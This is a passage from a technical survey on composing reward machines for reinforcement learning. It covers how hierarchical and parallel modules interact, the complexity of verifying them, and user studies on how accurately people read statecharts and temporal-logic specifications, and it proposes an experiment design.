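The middle action is best, but an agent that evaluates each goal separately would reject it because it misses each goal half the time. In this environment, each of the $2^n - 1$ non-empty sets of $n$ goals has its own best action, so no small collection of stored policies is enough for all of them.

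This is a worst case, and mild randomness did much less damage in their experiments. In a grid with 16 goals, they randomly replaced the agent's intended move with a probability of up to 0.5. At low probabilities, the combined policies stayed close to optimal without further training, but fell further behind as the probability increased.

### Where one module hands over to the next

The recipient's location affects which of the two coffee machines is the better choice only through distance. If the recipient moved to the left end of the grid, the nearer machine would become the better choice, but the reward machine's states and edges would stay the same. A reviewer who has only the diagram therefore can't tell which policy for getting coffee is best for the whole task.

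The same dependence appears in continuous environments through speed. In the water domain, the agent may have to slow down before touching one ball to be well placed to reach the next. Levina and colleagues tested how much this matters by giving each subtask a fixed reward of 1, not adjusted for episode length. The agent then settled on sub-optimal policies with both three and five balls. When trained without the adjustment, the robot did not slow down as it ran to the leftmost position, which made its overall route worse.

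A subtask can't cause this problem if it always ends in the same environment state and the agent triggers no other events on the way. For example, if there is only one coffee machine and the agent's position is the whole environment state, the fastest way to get the coffee is also the best start for whatever follows. The order of the subtasks can still matter. With two coffee machines or another moving agent, the subtask can end in several different states, and which one is best may depend on the rest of the task.

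Accounting for every such dependence would bring back the exponential growth. With five balls, the agent would need a policy for each combination of a ball and a set of other balls still to be touched, or 80 policies instead of five. QCoRM needs only five because the agent touches each ball once per episode, so each policy can adapt to its place in the best order found so far. If a different start required another order, the same five policies might no longer work well together.

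## Checking how modules interact

Modules that are each correct can still work badly together, just as policies that are each optimal for their own subtask can. A reviewer who reads the coffee, mail and parcel modules separately can confirm that each requires a pick-up followed by a delivery. But this doesn't show whether the agent can deliver the mail while it still holds the coffee, which depends on the rule that combines the modules.

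### Local and global questions

How much a reviewer has to read depends on the question and on whether the modules run side by side or call one another:

| Question | Modules side by side | Modules called by a root |
|---|---|---|
| What completes the mail errand? | the mail module | the mail module, and any module that might be active when the agent picks up the mail |
| Can the agent earn a reward after touching a decoration? | the decoration module | the root and every module |
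| Can the agent earn a reward at all? | all modules together | the root and each module it calls, one at a time |

The middle column applies when every module takes a transition whenever it has an edge for an event, and the task gives reward only when all modules accept. The accepted traces are then the intersection of the modules' languages. Since $L(A) \cap L(B) \subseteq L(A)$, adding a module can only remove accepted traces. If the decoration module never accepts after a decoration, the whole task can't give reward after one either, and the reviewer can confirm this without reading the other modules.

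Permissions don't carry over in this way. Even if the mail module allows the agent to collect mail at any time, another module can still forbid it. When modules call one another, prohibitions don't carry over either, because a module's rules apply only while it is active.

### Searching a hierarchy

Many global questions reduce to *reachability*, which is whether some sequence of events leads from the initial state to a given state. In a flat machine, a program can check this by following edges from the initial state and marking every state it finds, which takes time proportional to the number of states and edges.

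Calls need not make this much slower. Alur and Yannakakis, in *Model Checking of Hierarchical State Machines*, which first appeared in 1998, give an algorithm that searches each module only once:

1. Follow the edges of the top module.
2. At the first call to a module, search that module and record which of its exits the search reached.
3. At any later call to the same module, reuse the recorded result.

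A digital clock can be modeled as a hierarchy in which a cycle of 24 hours calls a cycle of 60 minutes, which calls a cycle of 60 seconds. A search only has to visit the hierarchy's 144 vertices, whereas the flat version has 86,400. If the hours, minutes and seconds were three machines running side by side, a program would have to build their product, which also has 86,400 states.

The algorithm can't distinguish between calls to the same module. It can establish that the agent can hold the mail, but not whether the agent can do so after delivering the coffee. To answer such questions without flattening the hierarchy, Alur and Yannakakis combine it with a small automaton that tracks the relevant events. For example, three states are enough to check whether the agent can earn a reward after touching a decoration: no decoration touched yet, decoration touched, and reward earned afterwards.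 If the automaton has $a$ states and size $|A|$, and the hierarchy has size $|K|$, the check takes time at most proportional to $a^2 \cdot |A| \cdot |K|$.

### Modules that run side by side

For modules that run side by side, the corresponding question is whether any trace makes them all accept. Kozen proved in 1977 that this problem is PSPACE-complete, so it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory polynomial in the input size. Every known algorithm for it takes exponential time in the worst case.

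A construction in Wehar (2025), *Unconditional Time and Space Complexity Lower Bounds for Intersection Non-Emptiness*, shows where the difficulty comes from. A trace lists the steps of a computer program, including which memory cell it uses at each step and what it reads or writes there. One small automaton per cell stores that cell's current bit and rejects the trace if the program reads a different value. Two more groups, with one automaton per memory cell and one per input position, check how the program moves at each step and what it reads from its input. One more automaton checks the instructions. All the automata accept only if the trace is a correct and complete run of the program, so a reviewer could approve each automaton quickly and still not know whether the program ever finishes.

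The standard method searches the product, which takes $n^{O(k)}$ time for $k$ automata and an input of size $n$. Wehar shows that if a 1985 conjecture by Kasai and Iwata is true, no algorithm for a fixed $k$ runs in time $n^{k-\varepsilon}$ for any $\varepsilon > 0$. Without the conjecture, Wehar proves only that the general problem needs nearly quadratic time, far less than the exponential time of known algorithms.

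The errand modules are much easier to check. Each accepts once its pick-up and then its recipient have occurred, and extra events can't undo this. If each module accepts some trace on its own, all of them accept those traces joined end to end. *On the Complexity of Intersection Non-emptiness for Star-Free Language Classes* (Arrighi, Fernau and colleagues, 2021) uses this property to show that a program can check such modules one at a time, with very little memory.

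A ban on a single event doesn't change this, because the program can delete every label containing that event and check what remains. But Arrighi and colleagues prove that a single module of a slightly more general kind makes the problem NP-hard. For example, one module might require the agent to go through a row of rooms and open exactly one door in each, left or right, while every other module accepts once the agent opens any of three particular doors. Deciding whether all the modules can accept is then the same as *satisfiability*, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions.

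The problem is no harder than NP-complete as long as no module can return to a state it has left. An edge that returns the coffee module from *held* to *not started* after a spill would break this condition.

Alur's *Formal Analysis of Hierarchical State Machines* reviews how hard it is to check machines that combine calls with parallel execution. Checking two hierarchies that run side by side is already PSPACE-complete. If designers can nest calls and parallel modules freely, and modules can share events at any level, the problem becomes EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory needed can grow exponentially with the size of the description. With $k$ nodes per module, $d$ modules in parallel and $m$ levels of nesting, there can be on the order of $k^{d^m}$ configurations. For $k = 3$ and $d = 2$, three levels give 6,561 and five give almost two quadrillion.

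| Arrangement | Difficulty of deciding whether the task can succeed |
|---|---|
| One flat machine | linear time |
| Hierarchy with calls only (no contexts) | linear time |
| Side by side, each waiting for events in order | very little memory |
| Side by side, no module returns to an earlier state | NP-complete |
| Side by side, any flat modules | PSPACE-complete |
| Calls and parallel modules mixed freely | EXPSPACE-complete |

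These are worst cases, and a small task can be easy to check in any of these arrangements. Ten errands and a decoration module have at most 118,098 configurations, which a program can check one by one. With twenty errands, the maximum is about seven billion.

### Calls that can never start

The linear-time result for hierarchies doesn't fully apply to hierarchies of reward machines, because Alur and Yannakakis's calls have no contexts, the conditions that a label must meet for a call to start. In Furelos-Blanco and colleagues' definition, one label must satisfy the contexts of all nested calls at once. Suppose a designer writes this chain:

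| Caller | Machine called | Context |
|---|---|---|
| root | $M_1$ | coffee or mail |
| $M_1$ | $M_2$ | not coffee |
| $M_2$ | leaf | not mail |

A label can satisfy any two of these contexts but not all three, so the root's call can never start. A reviewer would have to read all three machines together to notice this.

The same construction proves that the general problem is NP-hard. (This proof is derived from the definitions rather than taken from the paper.) Take any satisfiability problem whose conditions $C_1, \ldots, C_m$ each offer three alternatives, such as "$x$ or not $y$ or $z$". Build $m$ machines with two states and one edge each. Machine $i$ calls machine $i+1$ with context $C_i$, and the last machine calls the leaf with context $C_m$. The exit condition of the first machine is then

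$$\xi = C_1 \wedge C_2 \wedge \cdots \wedge C_m,$$

so its call can start if and only if some label satisfies every condition. Deciding whether such conditions can all be satisfied is a standard NP-complete problem.

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues require each context to be a list of conjunctions joined by "or". This makes a single context easy to check but doesn't help with nested ones, because multiplying out ten contexts with three conjunctions each can produce 59,049 combinations.

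This difficulty doesn't matter in practice for the errand task, because its seven propositions allow only 128 labels and a program can try them all. If at most one event can occur per step, there are only eight labels, including the empty one.

### Breaking ties at the root

A label with two pick-ups can enable two calls at once, so the designer has to decide which errand takes priority. If the order is coffee, mail, parcel, the call for the mail needs the condition "no coffee pick-up", and the call for the parcel needs both "no coffee pick-up" and "no mail pick-up". The designer can drop a condition once the errand it refers to is complete.

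In a root state with $j$ errands left, each pair of errands needs one such condition, so there are $j(j-1)/2$. Summing over all the root states for $N$ errands gives

$$\sum_{j=2}^{N} \binom{N}{j}\frac{j(j-1)}{2} = \frac{N(N-1)}{2}\cdot 2^{N-2}.$$

| Errands | Root states | Calls | Tie-breaking conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 12 | 6 |
| 5 | 32 | 80 | 80 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 5,120 | 11,520 |

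Leaving out any of these conditions makes the root nondeterministic. A designer may also give the coffee priority in one state and the mail in another, which is harder to notice because the hierarchy remains deterministic. The safest approach is to write the priority list once and have a program generate the conditions from it. The conditions are unnecessary if no two items share a cell, but the reviewer can only know this from the office layout.

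Modules that run side by side need no tie-breaking for pick-ups, because the coffee and mail modules can both move on the same label.

### Three outcomes at a shared desk

Now suppose that all three items go to one desk. The agent picks up the coffee, picks up the mail and visits the desk, but hasn't yet fetched the parcel. The three module diagrams are the same in each row of this table:

| How the modules combine | Coffee | Mail | Deliveries |
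|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side, any module with an edge for the event moves | delivered | delivered | 2 |
| Called by a root | delivered | not started | 1 |
| Side by side, a shared event must move every module or none | held | held | 0 |

The first row follows Corazza and colleagues' rule for parallel composition. The third follows Neary and colleagues' stricter rule, under which the missing parcel blocks both deliveries. In the second row, which shows the hierarchy, the mail pick-up has no effect because the coffee module is active.

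In all three cases, a reviewer who reads the mail module would conclude that mail followed by the desk completes the errand, but this is true only in the first case.

### A ban written in one module

If only the coffee module bans decorations, the part of the task that the ban covers depends on which of the module's states have the edge that enforces it and on how the modules combine. The table below counts the unfinished configurations in which touching a decoration makes the task fail.

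| Coffee states with a decoration edge | Side by side | Called by a root |
|---|---|---|
| Held | 9 of 26 | 4 of 19 |
| Not started and held | 18 of 26 | 8 of 19 |
| Not started, held and delivered | 26 of 26 | not allowed |

When the modules run side by side, the coffee module keeps reading events while the agent carries the mail, so a complete set of edges enforces the rule against touching decorations throughout the task. If the designer omits the edge from *delivered*, the agent can touch decorations freely once it has delivered the coffee. If walking through them is beneficial, the agent may then learn to deliver the coffee first.

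In the hierarchy, *delivered* is the coffee module's accepting state. Control returns to the root as soon as the module reaches it, and accepting states can't have outgoing edges, so no edges in the coffee module can protect the mail errand.

The middle row includes a side effect of calls. With a decoration edge from *not started*, touching a decoration starts the coffee call and immediately fails the task, but only if the call's context allows decorations. If the root's designer has added "no decoration" to the context as a precaution, touching a decoration no longer starts the call or fails the task.

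### An edit that affects other modules

Suppose the designer decides that the agent may fetch an empty cup before going to the coffee machine, and adds "cup" to the coffee module as an alternative first event. Nobody edits the root or the mail module. The agent then passes the cups on its way to collect the mail:

| Event | Active machine before the edit | Active machine after the edit |
|---|---|---|
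| cup | root | coffee module |
| mail pick-up | mail module | coffee module |
| mail recipient | root, with the mail complete | coffee module |

Before the edit, this trace completes the mail errand. After the edit, the errand doesn't start, because the coffee module is waiting for coffee. Comparing the old and new versions of the mail module would show no difference.

The edit also breaks the tie-breaking conditions, because a label with both a cup and the mail now enables two calls. The designer has to also exclude the cup wherever the root excludes the coffee pick-up. With $N$ errands, this takes $(N-1)\cdot 2^{N-2}$ corrections, which is four for three errands and 2,304 for ten.

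Running the modules side by side prevents this failure, since the mail module registers the pick-up whatever state the coffee module is in. But Neary and colleagues' rule allows a different one. Suppose the designer adds an edge for spilling the coffee, which returns the coffee module to *not started* if the agent picks up the mail while holding the coffee. The mail pick-up is now a shared event, so it can occur only when the coffee module is in *held*, the only state with an edge for it. The agent can therefore pick up the mail only by spilling a coffee, and has to fetch another to complete the task. Under Corazza and colleagues' rule, the same diagrams let the agent collect the mail first and avoid the spill.

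### Statecharts and their descendants

Software engineers faced similar choices with statecharts, nested state diagrams that Harel introduced in 1987. Alur and Yannakakis list several later languages with the same kind of nesting, including Modecharts, RSML and the Unified Modeling Language. These languages differ in their rules, such as whether a nested machine can have more than one exit.

In one variation that Alur and Yannakakis describe, an edge that leaves a nested machine can act as an interrupt, which the system may take whenever control is anywhere inside that machine. A designer could then put the whole errand hierarchy inside one box and ban decorations with a single decoration edge from the box to a rejecting state. In Furelos-Blanco and colleagues' hierarchies, the same ban takes ten edges. Someone used to interrupts could easily assume, wrongly, that a decoration edge at the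 root of these hierarchies covers every module below it.

The meaning of a diagram also depends on how its parallel parts interact. Girault, Lee and Lee (1999), in *Hierarchical Finite State Machines with Multiple Concurrency Models*, point out that statecharts and their variants tie the rules for state machines closely to the rules for running them in parallel. They argue that designers should choose the two separately. The three outcomes at the shared desk are a good reason to do the same for reward machines and to write the chosen rule next to the diagrams.

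### Narrow interfaces

Restricting how modules can affect one another makes them easier to check. For designs that mix calls and parallel execution, Alur describes how deciding reachability is PSPACE-complete rather than EXPSPACE-complete if parallel hierarchies can synchronise only at their top level. For reward machines, this would mean keeping shared events out of called modules.

The number of exits matters too. One useful question is whether the agent can still complete the task from every state that isn't rejecting. For questions of this kind, Alur and Yannakakis's algorithm takes time proportional to at most

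$$|K| \cdot 2^{|\varphi|\,d},$$

where $|\varphi|$ is the length of the formula that expresses the question and $d$ is the largest number of exits of any module. A second exit, perhaps to distinguish hot coffee from cold, squares the exponential factor.

A designer can also list each module's interface beside its diagram. For the coffee module under calls, the list would show that it starts on a coffee pick-up, ends at the coffee's recipient, fails on a decoration and ignores everything else while active. The cup edit would change the first item, so the reviewer would know to check the root. The last item means that the agent can't overlap errands.

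### Contracts between modules

A contract goes further by stating what a module guarantees and what it assumes about the rest of the system. The mail module guarantees that it accepts only after a pick-up followed by a delivery. To conclude that every such sequence completes the errand, the reviewer also has to assume that the module reads every event from the start. This assumption holds when the modules run side by side and move independently, but not when one module calls another. Stating the assumption in the contract would reveal this problem.

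Corazza and colleagues' method for teams works similarly. In their flooded building, the assumption is the automaton that describes the one-way ramp, and the guarantee is that the team succeeds whenever every agent completes its own machine. Their test of whether the agents' machines combine to form the team's machine also removes the need for tie-breaking. Each agent can trigger only one event per step, and when the test succeeds, the order in which the machines read simultaneous events doesn't affect the result.

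Contracts don't remove the computation needed to check interactions. Corazza and colleagues cite an algorithm for deriving an agent's machine whose running time grows at most as the seventh power of the number of states in the team machine. This is polynomial, but the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of subtasks. A contract also has to cover the interaction that causes the problem, and the designer may not have thought of that interaction.

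### Unfolding only what a question needs

Programs can check hierarchies without first converting them to flat machines. *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Hierarchical Reactive Machines*, by Alur, Grosu and McDougall, presents algorithms that do this for a visual language that includes reusable modules and exceptions.

For modules that run side by side and pay only when all accept, a program can often prove that something never happens without building the whole product:

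1. Start with the modules that mention the events in question.
2. Search for a trace that breaks the claim and that these modules accept.
3. If there is none, stop. The claim holds for the full task, because adding modules can only remove traces.
4. Otherwise, run the trace through the remaining modules. If they all accept it, the failure is real. If one rejects it, add that module and search again.

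With a separate decoration module, the program searches two states to prove that the agent can't earn a reward after touching a decoration. If the ban is in the coffee module but the edge from *delivered* is missing, the program first finds the trace "coffee, coffee's recipient, decoration". The mail module rejects this trace because the agent hasn't delivered any mail, so the program adds that module. It then adds the parcel module for the same reason. Only with all three modules can it confirm the failure, by finding a trace in which the agent delivers the coffee, touches a decoration and completes the other two errands.

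This check treats every sequence of events as possible, so if it finds none that breaks a rule, no office allows a violation. An office's layout may still prevent a violation that the check finds, as the one-way ramp does in Corazza and colleagues' building.

A reviewer could also look for interactions by asking for the product of two modules at a time. Ten errands have 45 pairs with nine states each, or 405 states in total, compared with 59,049 for the full product. But pairwise products can miss interactions among three or more errands. If the agent can carry only two items and a separate module rejects the task when it picks up a third, none of the 45 diagrams would show the limit, because the agent can still carry any two items together.

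## Whether people read divided machines more accurately

Software can search for a trace that breaks a rule, but a person still has to decide whether the machine describes the intended task. Dividing the machine gives that person shorter diagrams. The closest experiments, which used statecharts from software engineering, give little support to the expectation that shorter diagrams are easier to read correctly.

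### Boxes around states

A *composite state* in a statechart is a box around several states, so one edge leaving the box can replace many separate edges. *Assessing the understandability of UML statechart diagrams with composite states* (Cruz-Lemus, Genero and colleagues, 2009) reports five experiments that compared diagrams of the same system with and without composite states. The diagrams had 10 to 25 states.

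In four of the experiments, each student read two diagrams of different systems, one with composite states and one without. In the fifth, each professional read only one diagram, and the groups were matched using a test from the day before. Participants could look at the diagram while they answered six to ten questions, mostly about how the system moves between states.

| Participants | System | Correct, flat diagram | Correct, composite states |
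|---|---|---|---|
| 55 fourth-year students | cash machine | 97% | 95% |
| | phone call | 95% | 93% |
| 178 second-year students | cash machine | 96% | 97% |
| | phone call | 95% | 90% |
| 14 PhD students | cash machine | 80% | 68% |
| | alarm clock | 87% | 79% |
| 13 undergraduates | cash machine | 92% | 91% |
| | alarm clock | 87% | 95% |
| 24 professionals | digital watch | 64% | 75% |

The last three groups also took two tests after handing the diagram back. The professionals who had read the version with composite states did better at solving new problems about the watch (37% against 26%) but worse at filling in missing words in a description of it (78% against 89%).

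Cruz-Lemus and colleagues suspect that composite states help experienced readers and help with more difficult tasks. Their evidence comes mainly from the professionals, whose results are weaker than they look. The paper's analysis of variance calls all three differences highly significant, with $F$ values of 258, 34 and 762, where $F$ compares the difference between groups with the spread within them. But these values come from a test of whether the average scores are zero. Recomputing the comparison between the groups from the published means and standard deviations gives 3.1, 1.9 and 7.4. Only the last is significant, and it favours the flat diagram. *Assessing the Understandability of UML Statechart Diagrams with Composite States* (Morasca, 2007), an earlier report on what appears to be the same experiment, found no sign of an improvement among practitioners, which agrees better with the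 recomputed values.

The combined evidence against composite states is also weaker than it looks. Across all five experiments, Cruz-Lemus and colleagues estimated an effect of −0.33 standard deviations on answers given with the diagram in view. The largest single effect, nearly −3, comes from the fourth-year students' cash machine, where the scores were 97% and 95%. The spreads printed for that comparison are impossibly small for a test with six questions because they are variances, not standard deviations. The PhD students' spreads appear to be standard errors, which also exaggerates their differences. Correcting these mistakes and a misplaced decimal point in the undergraduates' results shrinks the combined effect to about −0.17, on the border of statistical significance.

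The clearest remaining difference was among second-year students on the phone call, where those who read the version with composite states made about one extra mistake for every three students. Most of them had seen composite states only in the short training session before the experiment.

Deeper nesting didn't help either. In an earlier experiment that Cruz-Lemus and colleagues summarise, 38 students answered questions about one system drawn with no composite states, with one level of them, and with composite states nested inside others. The flat version was easiest to understand.

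### How far the statechart results apply

A composite state reduces the number of edges, but the diagram still shows every state. A hierarchy of reward machines can reduce the number of states as well, but the reader then has to look up each called module and remember where it returns. The statechart experiments didn't test this kind of reuse or modules that run in parallel.

They also used diagrams too small for a hierarchy to shrink much. For three errands carried out one at a time, a hierarchy removes only three of the flat machine's 20 states, so a reader has to learn how calls work for almost no benefit. For eight errands, it needs 280 states instead of 1,280. A small disadvantage at 20 states doesn't rule out a large advantage at 1,280, though both versions might be unreadable at that size.

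Readers could answer most of the questions by following particular events through the diagram. A reviewer of a reward machine must also answer questions about the whole machine, such as whether any sequence of events breaks a rule and still earns the reward. The closest evidence on such questions comes from research on temporal logic.

### Judging everything a specification allows

In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (2023), Siu, Leahy and Mann asked 62 people to check rules for a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home without running into stationary red opponents. Each participant saw a starting position and a specification in signal temporal logic, which limited where blue could be at various times. They then chose one of three answers: every permitted plan wins, some permitted plan loses, or no plan satisfies the specification.

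Participants answered 30 such questions each and got 45% right on average. Half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so someone who judged every one valid would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned towards that judgment, and were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan.

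The specifications came in three formats: the raw formula, English text with nested parts indented, and a decision tree. Participants preferred the text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. For reward machines, this suggests that removing unfamiliar symbols isn't enough to help people read them accurately. Length and nesting made no significant difference either, though the specifications ranged only from 17 to 49 symbols.

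Experience helped a little. The 13 participants familiar with formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems) were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. A reviewer's confidence is therefore poor evidence that a specification is correct.

### Asking readers to construct examples

If people stop at the first winning plan, making them look for more might help. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested this in *STL: Still Tricky Logic* with 55 participants and a simpler game, in which the agent had to reach a goal within 30 steps without passing next to an opponent. Each participant judged ten specifications as valid or invalid. A control group only gave answers. Two other groups first had to draw permitted paths to support their answer, either three that won for "valid" or one that lost for "invalid". In one of these groups, software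 rejected any path that broke the specification.

| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Draw paths, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Draw paths, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Drawing paths roughly doubled the time but produced no significant gain in accuracy. After Hurley and colleagues excluded people who had given up, the groups had only 13 to 15 members, so the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of about 16 percentage points. A smaller benefit remains possible. (The higher scores than in the 2023 experiment don't show that people had improved, because there were now two possible answers instead of three.)

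When a specification was invalid, participants who answered wrongly were more likely to have drawn paths that obeyed it. Even correct examples could mislead them, since they could find three winning paths and conclude that there were no losing ones. Without feedback, 34% of the paths broke the specification.

One participant took a more useful approach and imagined a robot that was trying to get caught. If that robot couldn't get caught, the participant only had to check whether it could fail to reach the goal in time. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for such cases, or having software find them and show them to the reader.

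### Misreadings that a diagram may avoid or replace

Some errors come from the notation itself. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied how people understand linear temporal logic. They had 90 students write and answer questions, then gave the most revealing questions to 57 other students and 29 researchers, and used them in interviews with 11 more students.

| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students |
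|---|---|---|---|
| Put a formula into English, wrong answers | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Put English into a formula, wrong answers | 47% | 28% | 47% |

Writing a specification was harder than reading one, even for researchers who had used the logic before. The reading errors followed patterns. "Red until green" requires the green light to come on eventually, but about half of the 57 students at least once treated it as true when red stays on forever. People also added an "always" that wasn't there, reading a formula that means "if red is on now, it will be on three steps from now" as a rule that applies at every step.

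The first mistake is harder to make with an automaton, because the machine waits in one state until green occurs and the reader can see whether that state is accepting. But some conventions of reward machines can cause the second mistake, adding "always". A reader who sees the context "no decoration" on a call to the coffee module may forget that it applies only when the call starts, and assume that the ban lasts until the coffee is delivered. Nobody has measured how often this happens, but Greenman and colleagues' results make it worth testing for.

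Other parts of the temporal logic experiments carry over less directly. Participants in the capture-the-flag games had to combine a specification with a map, whereas a reviewer can check many properties of a reward machine without knowing the layout. Many participants were also complete novices. A professional reviewer would presumably have more practice, although the experts' overconfidence suggests that practice with the notation may not be enough.

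Siu and colleagues also reanalysed Greenman and colleagues' data and found that Greenman's participants were better at deciding whether a single trace satisfies a formula than Siu's participants were at judging all permitted plans. The statechart scores fit this pattern, since most people could follow particular events through a diagram. The experiments differ in too many other ways to isolate the cause, but someone who can trace single runs correctly may still misjudge the machine as a whole.

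### No measurements for reward machines

A search of preprints through 2026 found no user study of reward machines, flat or divided. One may exist elsewhere, but the papers discussed here don't rely on one when they call reward machines interpretable. Creus Castanyer and colleagues, for example, print their generated machines and labelling code so that readers can judge them, but their experiments don't measure whether people find the mistakes.

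The literature on temporal logic has the same gap. Siu and colleagues examined 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed temporal logic made systems interpretable. Three cited relevant social science research, and none tested the claim on people other than the authors.

Authors who inspect their own reward machines also tend to inspect small ones. Most of the worked examples described earlier have between four and ten states, and Zheng and Yu's flat machine for the door is unusually large, with 32. An author can check an eight-state diagram in a few minutes and already knows what it should do, so these inspections are little evidence of how accurately a stranger would read a machine with several hundred states.

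A study of whether people read divided machines more accurately needs to compare a divided machine with an undivided one that represents the same behaviour. *ReShap* (2026) had 50 people predict the actions of an agent playing Ms. Pac-Man from a decision tree, and recorded their accuracy, response times and trust. This shows how to measure whether people can use a model, but because *ReShap* tested only one representation, it can't show whether the tree makes prediction easier.

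### A task with three equivalent diagrams

The freely interleaved errand task is a poor choice for such a study, because a hierarchy with one module per errand describes a different task. If the agent carries one item at a time, the flat machine and the hierarchy describe the same behaviour. The parallel version can match them with an extra two-state module that tracks whether the agent's hands are empty or full. Each pick-up or delivery is then a shared event that changes the state of either every module that lists it or none of them, so the agent can't pick up the mail with its hands full.

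The reward arrives when every errand is complete, and events come one at a time. These are the numbers of written states, without rejecting states:

| Errands | Flat | Called by a root | Side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| 3 | 20 | 17 | 11 |
| 5 | 112 | 47 | 17 |
| 8 | 1,280 | 280 | 26 |

The number of configurations in each row equals the number of flat states, so the study can vary how the machine is divided without changing the task.

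This task favours parallel modules because the root of the hierarchy still doubles in size with each errand. To test calls fairly, the study should add a second task that repeats a routine, such as the one for which a ten-level hierarchy needs 30 written states instead of 1,025. Only the flat machine and the hierarchy would be compared on that task.

### Planting the same error in each version

For a fair comparison, an error must change the behaviour of all three versions in the same way. Suppose the description says that the task fails if the agent carries the mail through a wet corridor. Leaving out the edge that enforces this rule would be an error inside a module. An error between modules could force the agent to deliver the coffee before fetching the parcel, although the description allows any order.

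| Error | Flat | Called by a root | Side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty for wet mail, 3 errands | 4 edges missing | 1 edge missing | 1 edge missing |
| No penalty for wet mail, 8 errands | 128 edges missing | 1 edge missing | 1 edge missing |
| Parcel must wait for coffee, 3 errands | 2 edges missing | 2 calls missing | 1 edge added |
| Parcel must wait for coffee, 8 errands | 64 edges missing | 64 calls missing | 1 edge added |

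The added edge in the last column is easy to overlook. It is labelled "parcel pick-up" and leads from the coffee module's *delivered* state back to itself. On its own it does nothing, but it makes parcel pick-up a shared event. Pick-up can then happen only when the coffee module is in *delivered*, even though the parcel module itself looks correct.

A flat machine repeats each mistake in many places, which could make the mistake easier to find, or harder if the reader takes the consistent pattern for the intended design. The study should therefore also include errors in only one of the flat machine's copies of a rule, such as a wet-mail rule that is missing only after the agent has delivered the coffee. The divided versions would need extra states or edges to reproduce that behaviour, so this kind of error might be harder to make in them.

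### Questions, groups and measurements

Each participant would read machines of all four sizes in only one form, because seeing the same task in another form could give away the answers. Testing three forms, each with and without a simulator, would require six groups. If scores vary about as much as in Hurley and colleagues' experiment, detecting a difference of 10 percentage points between two groups would take about 36 people in each, or 216 in total. Detecting a five-point difference would take about four times as many people.

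For each machine, participants would:

1. read a description of the task and say whether the machine matches it, and if not, where it differs;
2. answer a local question, such as "Does the task fail if the agent takes the mail through the wet corridor?";
3. answer a global question, such as "Can the agent deliver the parcel before the coffee?";
4. rate their confidence in each answer.

The open question comes first because the other two questions hint at the errors. Half of the machines should be correct, and the analysis should count missed errors and false alarms separately. Otherwise, a tendency to approve everything, like the one Siu and colleagues found, could be mistaken for accuracy.

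All participants need training in the rules of their version and a short test on them. Otherwise, a reader might miss the blocked parcel only because they didn't know how shared events work. The study should also recruit people with and without experience in automata, since Cruz-Lemus and colleagues' suspicion about experience remains unresolved.

In the simulator groups, participants could enter a sequence of events and see the machine's states and reward after each event. The software would record the sequences they tried. If the simulator doubles the time participants take, as drawing paths did, it has to be compared with reading the diagram for twice as long.

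### Which results would favour division

The case for division would be strong if readers of a divided machine found the blocked parcel more often than readers of the flat machine at 112 and 1,280 configurations, without more false alarms and in no more time. They would also have to be accurate in absolute terms, because outperforming people who are guessing at a 1,280-state diagram would show little. Hurley and colleagues consider accuracy between 60% and 70% unacceptable for most practical uses.

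If readers of divided machines found the missing wet-mail rule more often than readers of undivided machines, but missed the blocked parcel at least as often, division would only have moved the difficulty to the interactions between modules. High confidence in those wrong answers would make the problem worse, because a reviewer who feels sure after reading every module has no reason to check further.

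The statechart experiments suggest that people may read the flat machine at least as accurately as the divided ones at 8 and 20 configurations. If so, designers would have a rough size below which they should leave a machine in one piece, though larger machines might still be worth dividing. That size might also differ between the parallel version and the hierarchy, since the parallel version has 17 written states for five errands and the hierarchy has 47.

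With a simulator, people might read all the forms equally accurately. If everyone found the errors, designers could choose whichever form suits the agent or the learning algorithm. If everyone still missed the blocked parcel, the recorded sequences would show whether they had tried to fetch the parcel first. Readers who never tried it would need a tool that proposes unusual sequences. Those who tried it and still approved the machine probably misunderstood the task description or the simulator's output.
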